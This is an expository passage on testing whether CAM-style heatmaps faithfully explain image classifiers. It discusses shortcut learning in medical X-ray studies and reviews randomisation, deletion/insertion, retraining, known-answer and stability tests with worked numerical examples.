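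A network can also memorise a lot and still do well on new images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a vision transformer was trained to classify ImageNet photographs using their correct labels. The researchers also gave every training image a random label, and trained a single extra layer to predict these random labels from the transformer's features. It got roughly 70% of them right. It could not do this with the features of an untrained transformer, so the information that identified individual images came from training. Even if we could detect memorisation perfectly, we therefore could not use it to work out the gap between a network's accuracy on training images and on new ones.

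There are more direct ways to study memorisation than heatmaps. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) uses gradients to measure how sensitive the loss is to each training example. The loss was highly sensitive to a few examples when the data was real, and to nearly all of them when it was random. This method compares training examples with each other, whereas a heatmap compares places within a single example.

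Published comparisons of class activation maps before and after overfitting are hard to find. The closest equivalent may be *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), which generates pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. The pictures from an under-trained and an overfitted network were worse than those from a well-trained one, but still recognisable. The well-trained network produced good pictures even though it scored 22 points lower on validation images (57.4%) than on training images (79.5%).

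### Why a shortcut can pass validation

Researchers usually set aside part of their data as a validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation and test images then often contain the same misleading cues as the training images.

Suppose a printed marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of training X-rays (380 of 400). A network that uses only the marker scores 95% in training and about 95% on new X-rays from the same source, so there is no gap between training and test accuracy. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis and the two diagnoses are equally common, its accuracy falls to 50%.

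A real network would probably also memorise the 20 exceptions, raising training accuracy to 100% while validation accuracy stayed at about 95%. This would look like a good model with slight overfitting. Delzer and Bender describe the same combination, in which a network learns a shortcut despite the few training examples that contradict it, because it easily overfits those examples. The size of the gap between training and validation accuracy therefore can't rule out a shortcut.

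In this example, only about five of every 100 validation images would contradict the marker. Reporting accuracy on those images separately would help, but five are too few for a reliable estimate. Delzer and Bender found that having so few such images made it hard to choose between models and training settings.

### Pneumonia and the metal token

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Recognising the hospital was therefore a good way to guess the diagnosis.

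AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set. Within each hospital system, where ranking by hospital is no better than guessing, the network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

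The well-known heatmaps from this study come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Its activation maps were often hot in the corners, and some highlighted the metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. Delzer and Bender, apparently referring to this study, describe a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. But the maps show only how a network could recognise the hospital, not that the pneumonia network used the tokens.

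The displayed maps also emphasise the tokens. For each cell, Zech and colleagues subtracted the Mount Sinai and Indiana scores from the NIH score, then subtracted the average over all cells, which removes evidence spread evenly across the image. When they tested the cells individually on 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to predict NIH with at least 95% certainty.

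Zech and colleagues concluded that the network didn't need the tokens, because most regions contained signs of which hospital an image came from, possibly due to differences in image processing or compression. Their conclusion is plausible, but cells in such a deep network respond to pixels far outside their own squares, so a token in the corner might influence many of them. Removing the tokens and testing the network again would give better evidence.

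The most convincing evidence that the pneumonia networks used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia came from another experiment. Zech and colleagues trained a network on each of five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the division of cases between the systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
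|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals, but they did no better on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the gap between internal and external results was statistically significant in every unbalanced set and absent in the balanced one.

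Zech and colleagues distinguish this failure from overfitting. They kept NIH and Mount Sinai patients who were in the training set out of the test set, and they stopped training when performance on a third set no longer improved. The networks performed well on internal test images that they had never seen.

Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, from those taken in its emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency X-rays were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

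### COVID-19 and the swapped markers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from a public collection of scientific figures and web images with X-rays without COVID-19 from NIH, as was done for several published models. Because each image's source matched its diagnosis perfectly, a network could use any consistent difference between the collections as a shortcut. Their network performed well on new images from the same collections, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

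They tested some other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did the original network when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which made the labels more comparable.

DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a method that scores individual pixels, instead of a CAM. It adds up gradients as it gradually changes a reference image into the image of interest, then averages the result over many references. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted left and right markers. They also marked the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart as important.

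The researchers then tested these suspicions by swapping the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The marker from the positive image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million (a change of 13.85 in log odds). The reverse swap divided the odds in the positive image by about 280. According to the reported p-values, only four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect than the marker in the negative image, and none did in the positive image.

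They also tested the effect of the shoulders, which tended to appear at the top edge of the COVID-19 images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, again a larger increase than all but four of the random patches produced. Because these experiments used individual images, they show that the network could respond strongly to markers and positioning, but not how often these determined its prediction.

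They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the borders. The original classifier reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. This suggests the generative network had changed features the classifier used, but it changed several at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of the markers.

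DeGrave and colleagues caution that good results at another hospital wouldn't fully rule out shortcuts. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could exploit it in either. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, and sex may be related to the diagnosis there too.

Researchers can also read the same region differently. DeGrave and colleagues regard the outline of the heart as a likely sign of a shortcut, because radiologists don't routinely use it to assess COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, and counts both as clinically relevant. The networks may have used the heart for different reasons, but the heatmaps alone cannot show whether they did.

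### A white square in the corner

Birchfield's textbook includes an experiment with a known shortcut. A small network learned to tell cats from automobiles in 32×32-pixel photographs, with 300 training images per class. A second network learned from the same photographs, except that every automobile had a white 5×5 square in the top-left corner. The experiment measured how often the hottest point of each heatmap fell in that corner, using both Grad-CAM and saliency maps. A saliency map shows the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel.

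| Network and test images | Accuracy | Saliency peak in corner | Grad-CAM peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, clean | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Original network, marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Shortcut network, marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

The accuracies show that the second network learned the shortcut. Because it would have mistaken marked cats for automobiles, it could have scored 98% on the marked images only if the square appeared just on automobiles. If the test set has equal numbers of cats and automobiles, the network must have recognised at least 96% of automobiles with the square and at most 30% without it.

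The marked images are a fair test of the heatmaps, and both methods do well. The clean images are harder to interpret, because Grad-CAM still peaks in the corner 92% of the time even though the square is missing. Birchfield attributes this to the network still relying on that spot, and also concludes that Grad-CAM is more trustworthy when the cue isn't visible, because averaging the gradients smooths out noise.

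This reading has some merit. Adding the square would change the network's prediction for most clean automobiles, so its output does depend on the corner. The network may even have a channel that responds to a corner without a square and raises the score for "cat", in which case the heat would be accurate.

But Grad-CAM multiplies weights by activations, so a channel that responds only to the square adds no heat when the square is absent. Something else must be active in the corner of nearly every clean photograph, and zero padding is an obvious candidate. The network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can recognise a corner only by the padding. A filter that has learned to respond to a bright patch beside the padding might respond weakly to any photograph's top-left corner.

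Grad-CAM could colour this weak response even if the response had no effect on the score. Birchfield's network follows a design from an earlier chapter and ends in global max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each channel. Suppose the network has two channels, each with a weight of 1, and three cells.

| | Corner | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
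| True contribution to the score | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The score of 8 comes entirely from the middle and right cells, so lowering the corner values from 3 to 0 would not change it. But Grad-CAM gives each channel an average weight of one third and adds up the activations, so its heatmap peaks in the corner.

The saliency map doesn't have this fault, because gradients flow back only through the cells that had the highest values. Its lower figure of 56% could therefore be closer to the truth, or it could be the result of noise, as Birchfield suggests. Nobody knows how often the peak should fall in the corner of a clean image, so 92% can't count as a better score than 56%.

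The original network is only a partial control. Its maps never peaked in the corner of marked images, so neither the white square nor the padding attracts the peak in every network of this design. There are no figures for its maps of clean images. More importantly, it never learned filters for the square, so it can't show whether the second network uses the weak response in an unmarked corner or discards it. Replacing that corner with an unmarked corner from another photograph and measuring the change in the score would help settle this.

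Even if the heat on clean images is an artefact, it probably exists because the network learned to detect the square. Someone who correctly dismissed the hot corner as a padding effect could still miss that the network had learned a shortcut.

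## Tests of whether a heatmap follows the model

Birchfield's unmarked photographs did not show whether the heat in the corner came from the network or from Grad-CAM, and looking at more heatmaps would not settle this. To test it, researchers change something that should matter if the map is faithful and measure the effect. Most of these tests are of four kinds.

| Test | What changes | What researchers measure | What a good result supports |
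|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | The network's weights or training labels | How much the map changes | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Deletion and insertion | The image, in the order given by the map | How fast the class probability falls or rises | The hottest pixels affect the output |
| Known answer | The task or network, so that only one region can matter | Whether the heat falls in that region | The method works on that task and network |
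| Stability | The method, the random seed or small details of the image | How well the maps agree | The map isn't an accident of one choice |

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A trained network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomising the top layer of a trained network and drawing a new map, then continuing downwards one block at a time until the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* also mentions shuffling a layer's trained weights instead of replacing them with random numbers. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels.

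Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps in several ways. Rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. A third measure compares edge directions.

An edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture, would fail this test because its outline of a bird, however convincing, is the same whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed at any stage of the randomisation and looked much like an edge detector's. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass.

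Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, a large CNN, its SSIM values stayed among the highest, close to those of Guided backpropagation. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often blank over much of the image, which lets many of the windows that SSIM compares match even if the hot spot moves.

The result can also depend on whether the test takes the sign of the values into account. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks were randomized. But its positive and negative values were so scrambled that the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

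A method can pass this test even if its original map is wrong. In the earlier two-cell example, with activations of 4 and 4 and final-layer weights of 2 and 0, Grad-CAM wrongly marks the right-hand cell. Replacing the weights with random values of −1 and 0.5 changes their average to −0.25, so both cells of the map become −1, and the map is blank once negative values are set to zero. Grad-CAM passes because its map has changed completely, despite the error in the original.

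Failing such a test can be more informative than passing it. For example, randomising the output layer leaves an EigenCAM map unchanged, which shows that the method does not depend on anything after the feature maps.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether a method passes can depend on the choice of task. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has one digit on an empty background. A good map of a trained network marks the digit, but a map of a random network may mark it too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can therefore match even if the method responds to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

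In one test, researchers deleted the bottom half of the digit in about half of the images and trained a network to tell which images were intact. Guided backpropagation, which had failed on the usual task, passed on this one because it gave clearly different maps of intact digits for the trained network and a random one.

Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model, but worry that this condition is too weak to help choose between methods, since both Guided backpropagation and plain gradients can meet it. They don't claim that meeting it makes Guided backpropagation a good method. They didn't test any CAM-style method.

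Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM in one window is

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c + 2\,m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{d + 2\,v_{AB}}{d + v_A + v_B}$$

The means of the two maps are $m_A$ and $m_B$, their variances are $v_A$ and $v_B$, their covariance (how far they vary together) is $v_{AB}$, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. If the two maps are independent noise, their expected covariance is zero and the second fraction is small. A program that coloured pixels at random would therefore get an excellent score, although its maps would contain no information about the network. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so methods that pass this noise on to the map score better on the test.

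Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may change only a little when a network's top layers are randomized. The layers below are still trained, and if they don't respond to a smooth lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay blank in the map. They saw this when they applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the score backwards through the network, to a VGG-16 with random upper layers. LRP still marked the lake and the grass as unimportant, and the outlines of a fish and of a golfer's flagstick stayed visible.

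Each block of a ResNet adds its input to its output, which lets much of the signal bypass a randomised layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores. If the output has changed so little, a faithful map should also look similar to the original map.

The same reasoning applies to CAMs. If only the layers above the last feature maps are randomized, the CAMs from before and after are weighted sums of the same feature maps, so both are zero wherever every channel is zero.

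In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred regions of the image in order of their heat and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, which had done better under randomisation. Randomisation can identify a method that ignores the model, but a larger change in the map doesn't show that one method is more faithful than another.

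### Deletion and insertion

The blurring experiment is a form of deletion, which removes the hottest pixels first and records the class probability after each step. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first. Both tests plot the probability against the share of the image changed and use the area under the curve as the score. If $p_j$ is the probability after $j$ of $n$ equal steps, the area is approximately

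$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{n-1} + \frac{p_n}{2}\right)$$

For example, suppose an image has four patches and the test changes one at a time.

| Test and order | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, hottest first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion, random | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.550 |
| Insertion, hottest first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.700 |
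| Insertion, random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

A faithful map should have a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve, and this map does better than a random order on both. The comparison with a random order is needed because the areas also depend on the network's initial confidence and its response to a blank image.

Deletion and insertion can disagree when the image contains the same evidence twice. If a network can recognise a cat from either ear, removing the ear that is hotter on the map barely lowers the probability of "cat", so the map does badly on deletion. Restoring that ear alone recovers the prediction, so the same map does well on insertion.

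A more serious problem is that a partly erased photograph is unlike anything in the training set. If black squares on a picture of a beach reduce the probability of "beach" from 0.9 to 0.2, the squares may have hidden the evidence the network was using, or they may have confused the network, and the curve looks the same either way.

### Retraining and better infilling

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", makes the erased images familiar to the network. Researchers erase, for example, the 10% of pixels that the map ranks highest in every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy, then repeat the process with larger shares. If the map found important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than when random pixels are erased. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several methods did about as well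 as random rankings in the ROAR experiments.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing three methods at five levels of erasure, with five training runs for each combination, requires training 75 new networks. The results also describe these new networks rather than the one that produced the maps.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies entirely on a printed marker and its heatmap correctly highlights it. After ROAR erases the markers, a new network trained on the altered images may learn to recognise pneumonia from the lungs and do almost as well. ROAR would then give a faithful map a poor score. The new network can also learn from the shape of the erased area. If the map outlines every bicycle, erasing the hot pixels leaves a bicycle-shaped gap that still reveals the class.

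ROAD keeps the original network and fills the erased area with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the erasure less conspicuous. This avoids retraining, but the result depends on the quality of the fill. A crude fill may still produce an image unlike those the network was trained on, while a good one may restore the erased evidence. For example, if the network recognises a zebra by its stripes, filling a small hole with matching stripes leaves it with the same evidence as before.

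### A comparison on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters in medical images. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 of the scans and tested seven explanation methods on 116 others. The network's accuracy was only 57% on the test scans, but a map can still be faithful to an inaccurate model.

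The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. The first two replaced the patches with black or white, whose values fell outside the range found in the test scans. The third used the darkest value in each image. The fourth, attention masking, left the patches out of the transformer's attention calculations, so they needed no replacement.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes. Lower values are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers and uses gradients to make the result specific to a class.

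| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even random removal scored 0.355, slightly above the one third expected from guessing among three classes. The patches probably disrupted the network so badly that their position hardly mattered. Someone using only black patches might have concluded that none of these maps contained much information.

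Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their results support a narrower claim, at least for the leading methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two lowest areas with every replacement, and their confidence intervals overlapped each time. Their lead over random order changed more, growing from less than 0.01 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking.

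HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with all four replacements and on insertion, where it scored 0.583 to Grad-CAM's 0.637. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover this network, which passes the features of each MRI slice through a second transformer before classification. The result is consistent with Cai's argument that averaging can help when a deep network's gradients are noisy.

Deletion measures the probability of one class, so it favours methods such as Grad-CAM, which explain a chosen class, over ordinary attention maps, which are the same for every class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, while a map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407.

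Grad-CAM's advantage over attention seems to come largely from information about the class. The comparison is not exact, because the averaged maps also used absolute gradients and kept contributions that normal Grad-CAM sets to zero.

Attention masking best separated the methods from random order, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled option. It avoids strange colours and edges, but a transformer given only half of its patches is still in an unfamiliar situation unless it was trained that way. Attention masking also can't be used on a CNN, which has no attention calculation.

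### The same test on leaves and hands

The images can affect the test result as much as the replacement does. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, built a small CNN that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.52% accuracy. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used a very similar network to recognise 38 hand signs with 96.37% accuracy. Both papers tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images and used a blurred copy of the image as the replacement.

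| Test | Images | Random order | The two CAM methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | Plants | 0.902 | 0.932 and 0.925 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Hands | 0.605 | 0.888 and 0.774 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Plants | 0.225 | 0.356 and 0.340 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Hands | 0.211 | 0.081 and 0.110 |

The best map's insertion score is 0.932, but random order gets 0.902. The highest possible score is 1, so the map covers only about 31% of the distance between random order and a perfect score. On the hand signs, Grad-CAM has a lower score, 0.888, but covers about 72% of the corresponding distance.

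The plant maps did clearly worse than random order on the deletion test. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and has signs of disease all over it, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact area. They consider insertion more informative here and conclude that the highlighted region contains the evidence the model uses. Their explanation is plausible, but it also implies that the model could probably have recognised the disease just as well from much of the unhighlighted leaf.

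Blurring pixels in random order isn't a neutral comparison for a smooth heatmap. It scatters the blur across the image and damages fine texture everywhere, whereas blurring the pixels that a CAM ranks highest affects one compact area and leaves the rest sharp. A fairer control would blur an equally compact area elsewhere, for example by using the heatmap of a different image.

The plant maps passed the randomisation test. When Mandal and colleagues randomised the classifier and the last stage of the network, the maps became nearly uniform. The maps therefore depended on what the network had learned, even though removing their hottest pixels degraded the prediction less than removing random pixels.

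Both papers also masked each image with its heatmap, so that only the warm areas stayed visible. On the hand signs, the average drop in confidence was 53.7% for Grad-CAM and 97.4% for Grad-CAM++. Ahmed and Syfullah suggest that the more compact Grad-CAM++ maps leave out context that the network needs. That may be true, but the masks would have to be the same size to test which method ranks the pixels better.

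### Tasks with a known answer

With deletion tests, researchers have to infer what the network uses. They can avoid this by designing a task in which only one part of the image reveals the label. Yona and Greenfeld divided ten ImageNet classes into two groups and made each image by joining one photograph from each group, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label always came from the first group, so a network that did well had to recognise the espresso and ignore the baboon.

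A ResNet-18 learned this task with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients marked only the espresso in the trained network, but marked both photographs in networks that had not learned the task. In another experiment, two networks were trained on the same images, which contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One learned to name the digit and the other to detect the added shape, each with 99% accuracy, and the maps marked the object each network had learned to use.

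These experiments show that the two gradient methods can respond to what a network has learned. However, the paper gives example maps rather than scores, so it doesn't show how often either method succeeds.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested CAM-style methods on a masked VGG16, and only HiResCAM left blank the dead zone, the part of the image the network cannot use. The modified networks of Draelos and Carin give more detail, because their single fully connected layer makes the contribution of every cell known. In their modified DenseNet, Grad-CAM's mean distance from the true contributions was 0.70 for potted plants and 2.80 for aeroplanes. Aeroplanes and birds had the largest distances in both the DenseNet and the ResNet. Grad-CAM's error on one class may therefore be a poor guide to its error on another, even in the same network.

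Known-answer tests usually show which region a network can't use, but not how much it uses each part of the remaining image. In the paired photographs, a correct map must not highlight the baboon, but nobody knows whether it should highlight the coffee, the cup or the saucer. A method can therefore pass by highlighting the correct half of the image, even if it highlights the wrong parts of that half.

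### Stability and disagreement

A heatmap is hard to trust if it changes after an invisible change to the image. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) measured this instability in networks trained to detect the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from pictures of single heartbeats. One ResNet-18 received ordinary black traces, and another received traces with colour filling the area under the part of the beat that matters for the diagnosis.

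Hutchinson and colleagues tested stability by comparing maps made before and after small changes to the image, where a score of 1 means the same pattern. They tested faithfulness by altering the highlighted areas and measuring how far the predicted risk fell. Localisation measures how well the heat stays within the relevant part of the trace. The table gives median results for the colour network at the patients' first visit.

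| Method | Stability | Faithfulness | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.693 |
| Occlusion | 0.999 | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.985 | 0.617 | 0.897 |
| LRP | 0.006 | 0.517 | 0.736 |

Grad-CAM was almost perfectly stable but had almost no measurable faithfulness. These results are compatible, because a program that drew the same red circle on every image would also be perfectly stable. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the low faithfulness to the coarse final grid, which is poorly suited to a thin line. Their explanation fits the design of a standard ResNet-18, which averages its last feature maps before one linear layer. Grad-CAM can therefore show each grid cell's contribution correctly and still fail to identify the pixels responsible.

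The faithfulness scores were closely related to the network's predicted risk, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, probably because altering an image can't lower a risk that is already near zero. The colour network's maps initially seemed much more faithful than the black-and-white network's, but this advantage disappeared on the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly. The comparisons in the table avoid this problem because they use the same network and heartbeats for every method.

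Maps can also differ between networks that have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of heart-trace models in which maps were unstable even across models with the same architecture. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different cues, so maps that disagree may each be right about their own network. Such disagreement still makes one network's heatmap weak evidence about what the next training run will learn, or about which signs of a disease are the most informative.

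When two methods disagree about the same network, image and class, they may be measuring different quantities, or one may be wrong. We can't always determine which from a good faithfulness score. On the MRI scans without lesions, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps, although both had an overall deletion area of 0.336. If several parts of an image contain similar evidence, removing them in different orders can lower the probability equally fast.

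Agreement between CAM methods can be just as hard to interpret. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM all make the same error in the two-cell example because they all apply one weight to each whole channel. Adding a fourth method that does the same would make the agreement look more convincing without adding evidence. Agreement between a CAM and an intervention on the image is stronger evidence, because covering a patch doesn't depend on how the CAM computes its weights.

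Even if a heatmap method does well in these tests on ordinary networks, someone can still deliberately train a model to give misleading maps while barely changing its predictions.

### Why overlap with the object is a different test

Many papers assess heatmaps by comparing them with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. If the heatmap and the outline each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33.

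Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map marks the tracks and has a low IoU. A high IoU is a sign of faithfulness only if the network really uses the object, which is what the heatmap was meant to show. Like IoU, asking people whether a map looks well focused on the object tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

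In the heartbeat study, guided backpropagation with black traces scored 0.805 for localisation but −0.116 for faithfulness. Its heat was mostly in the medically relevant area, yet altering the highlighted parts did not lower the predicted risk.

Draelos and Carin argue that a low IoU can be evidence about the network, rather than the method, only if a proof guarantees that the method shows the locations the network used. Such a proof exists for HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer, and for the original CAM on a network with global average pooling. HiResCAM's overall IoU was only about 29% on their modified ResNet and DenseNet, so they infer that these networks made some use of the background and other objects.

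That inference is weaker than the condition suggests. Draelos and Carin themselves say that classifiers tend to use small, distinctive parts of an object. If a network recognises a dog only by its head, and the head makes up 20% of the dog, a map that shows exactly what the network used has an IoU of 0.2 with the whole dog, even with no heat on the background. The guarantee also applies to cells, not pixels.

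A better measure for this purpose is the share of the map's positive values that falls outside the outline, which would be zero for a map that highlights only the dog's head. If the share is large, covering the background and running the network again can show whether the prediction depends on the background.

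## How often heatmaps reveal a faulty model

Even a map with no heat outside the object can come from a badly flawed model. For example, if a network told huskies from wolves by the colour of their fur, its maps would be red on the animals' heads and backs, as expected, but it would still misclassify a white wolf. Whether a heatmap reveals such a fault depends on what the fault looks like in the image and whether the reader already suspects it.

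### A location without a property

A CAM adds up the channels in each cell, so the map doesn't show which channels the heat came from. Suppose three channels are active in the cell over a husky's head. One responds to ear shape, one to fur texture and one to fur colour, and each has the value 3. Three networks share these channels but weight them differently. The last column gives the heat in the same cell after someone turns the photograph grey, assuming this sets the colour channel to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

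| Network relies on | Weights for shape, texture, colour | Heat in the cell | Heat in the grey photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Texture | 0, 2, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Colour | 0, 0, 2 | 6 | 0 |

The three networks give this cell the same heat in the original photograph, and the value is exact for each. The grey photograph shows which network relies on colour, but telling the other two apart would take a different edit, such as smoothing the fur.

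*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) shows a photograph of a husky with two almost identical heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the flute heatmap would learn where the network found evidence for a flute, but not what about a dog could count as such evidence. A map of the difference between the two classes might highlight different regions, but it would still show only where the evidence is.

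### Cues without a location

Some cues are spread over the whole image. One scanner may produce brighter images than another, and if sicker patients usually go to that scanner, brightness predicts the disease. If a network's score is the mean of the four cells in its map, an ordinary image with the map (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. On a brighter image with the same content, every cell rises by 2, so the map is (6, 2, 2, 2) and the score is 3.

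Brightness contributes two thirds of the new score, but min-max scaling turns both maps into (1, 0, 0, 0), which removes that contribution entirely. Dividing by the maximum instead gives (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for the brighter image, a faint tint that most people would probably take for noise. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals was close to this case, because most of its cells were each enough to identify the hospital.

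Other cues have a location, but people can't see them. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can classify sex and race from brain MRI, although clinicians generally can't reliably identify the features involved. Even a perfectly accurate heatmap of such a cue would mark brain tissue that looks like any other.

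### Faults that researchers planted

Measuring how often heatmaps expose a fault requires networks with known faults. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such networks by adding a cue to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed arthritis in knee X-rays or named dog breeds.

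The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how many switched to the class associated with the cue. They considered a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

The four heatmap methods tested were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. None of them is a CAM, so the scores are not direct evidence about Grad-CAM. One part of the argument still applies to it, because no heatmap can mark a tag in an image that has no tag.

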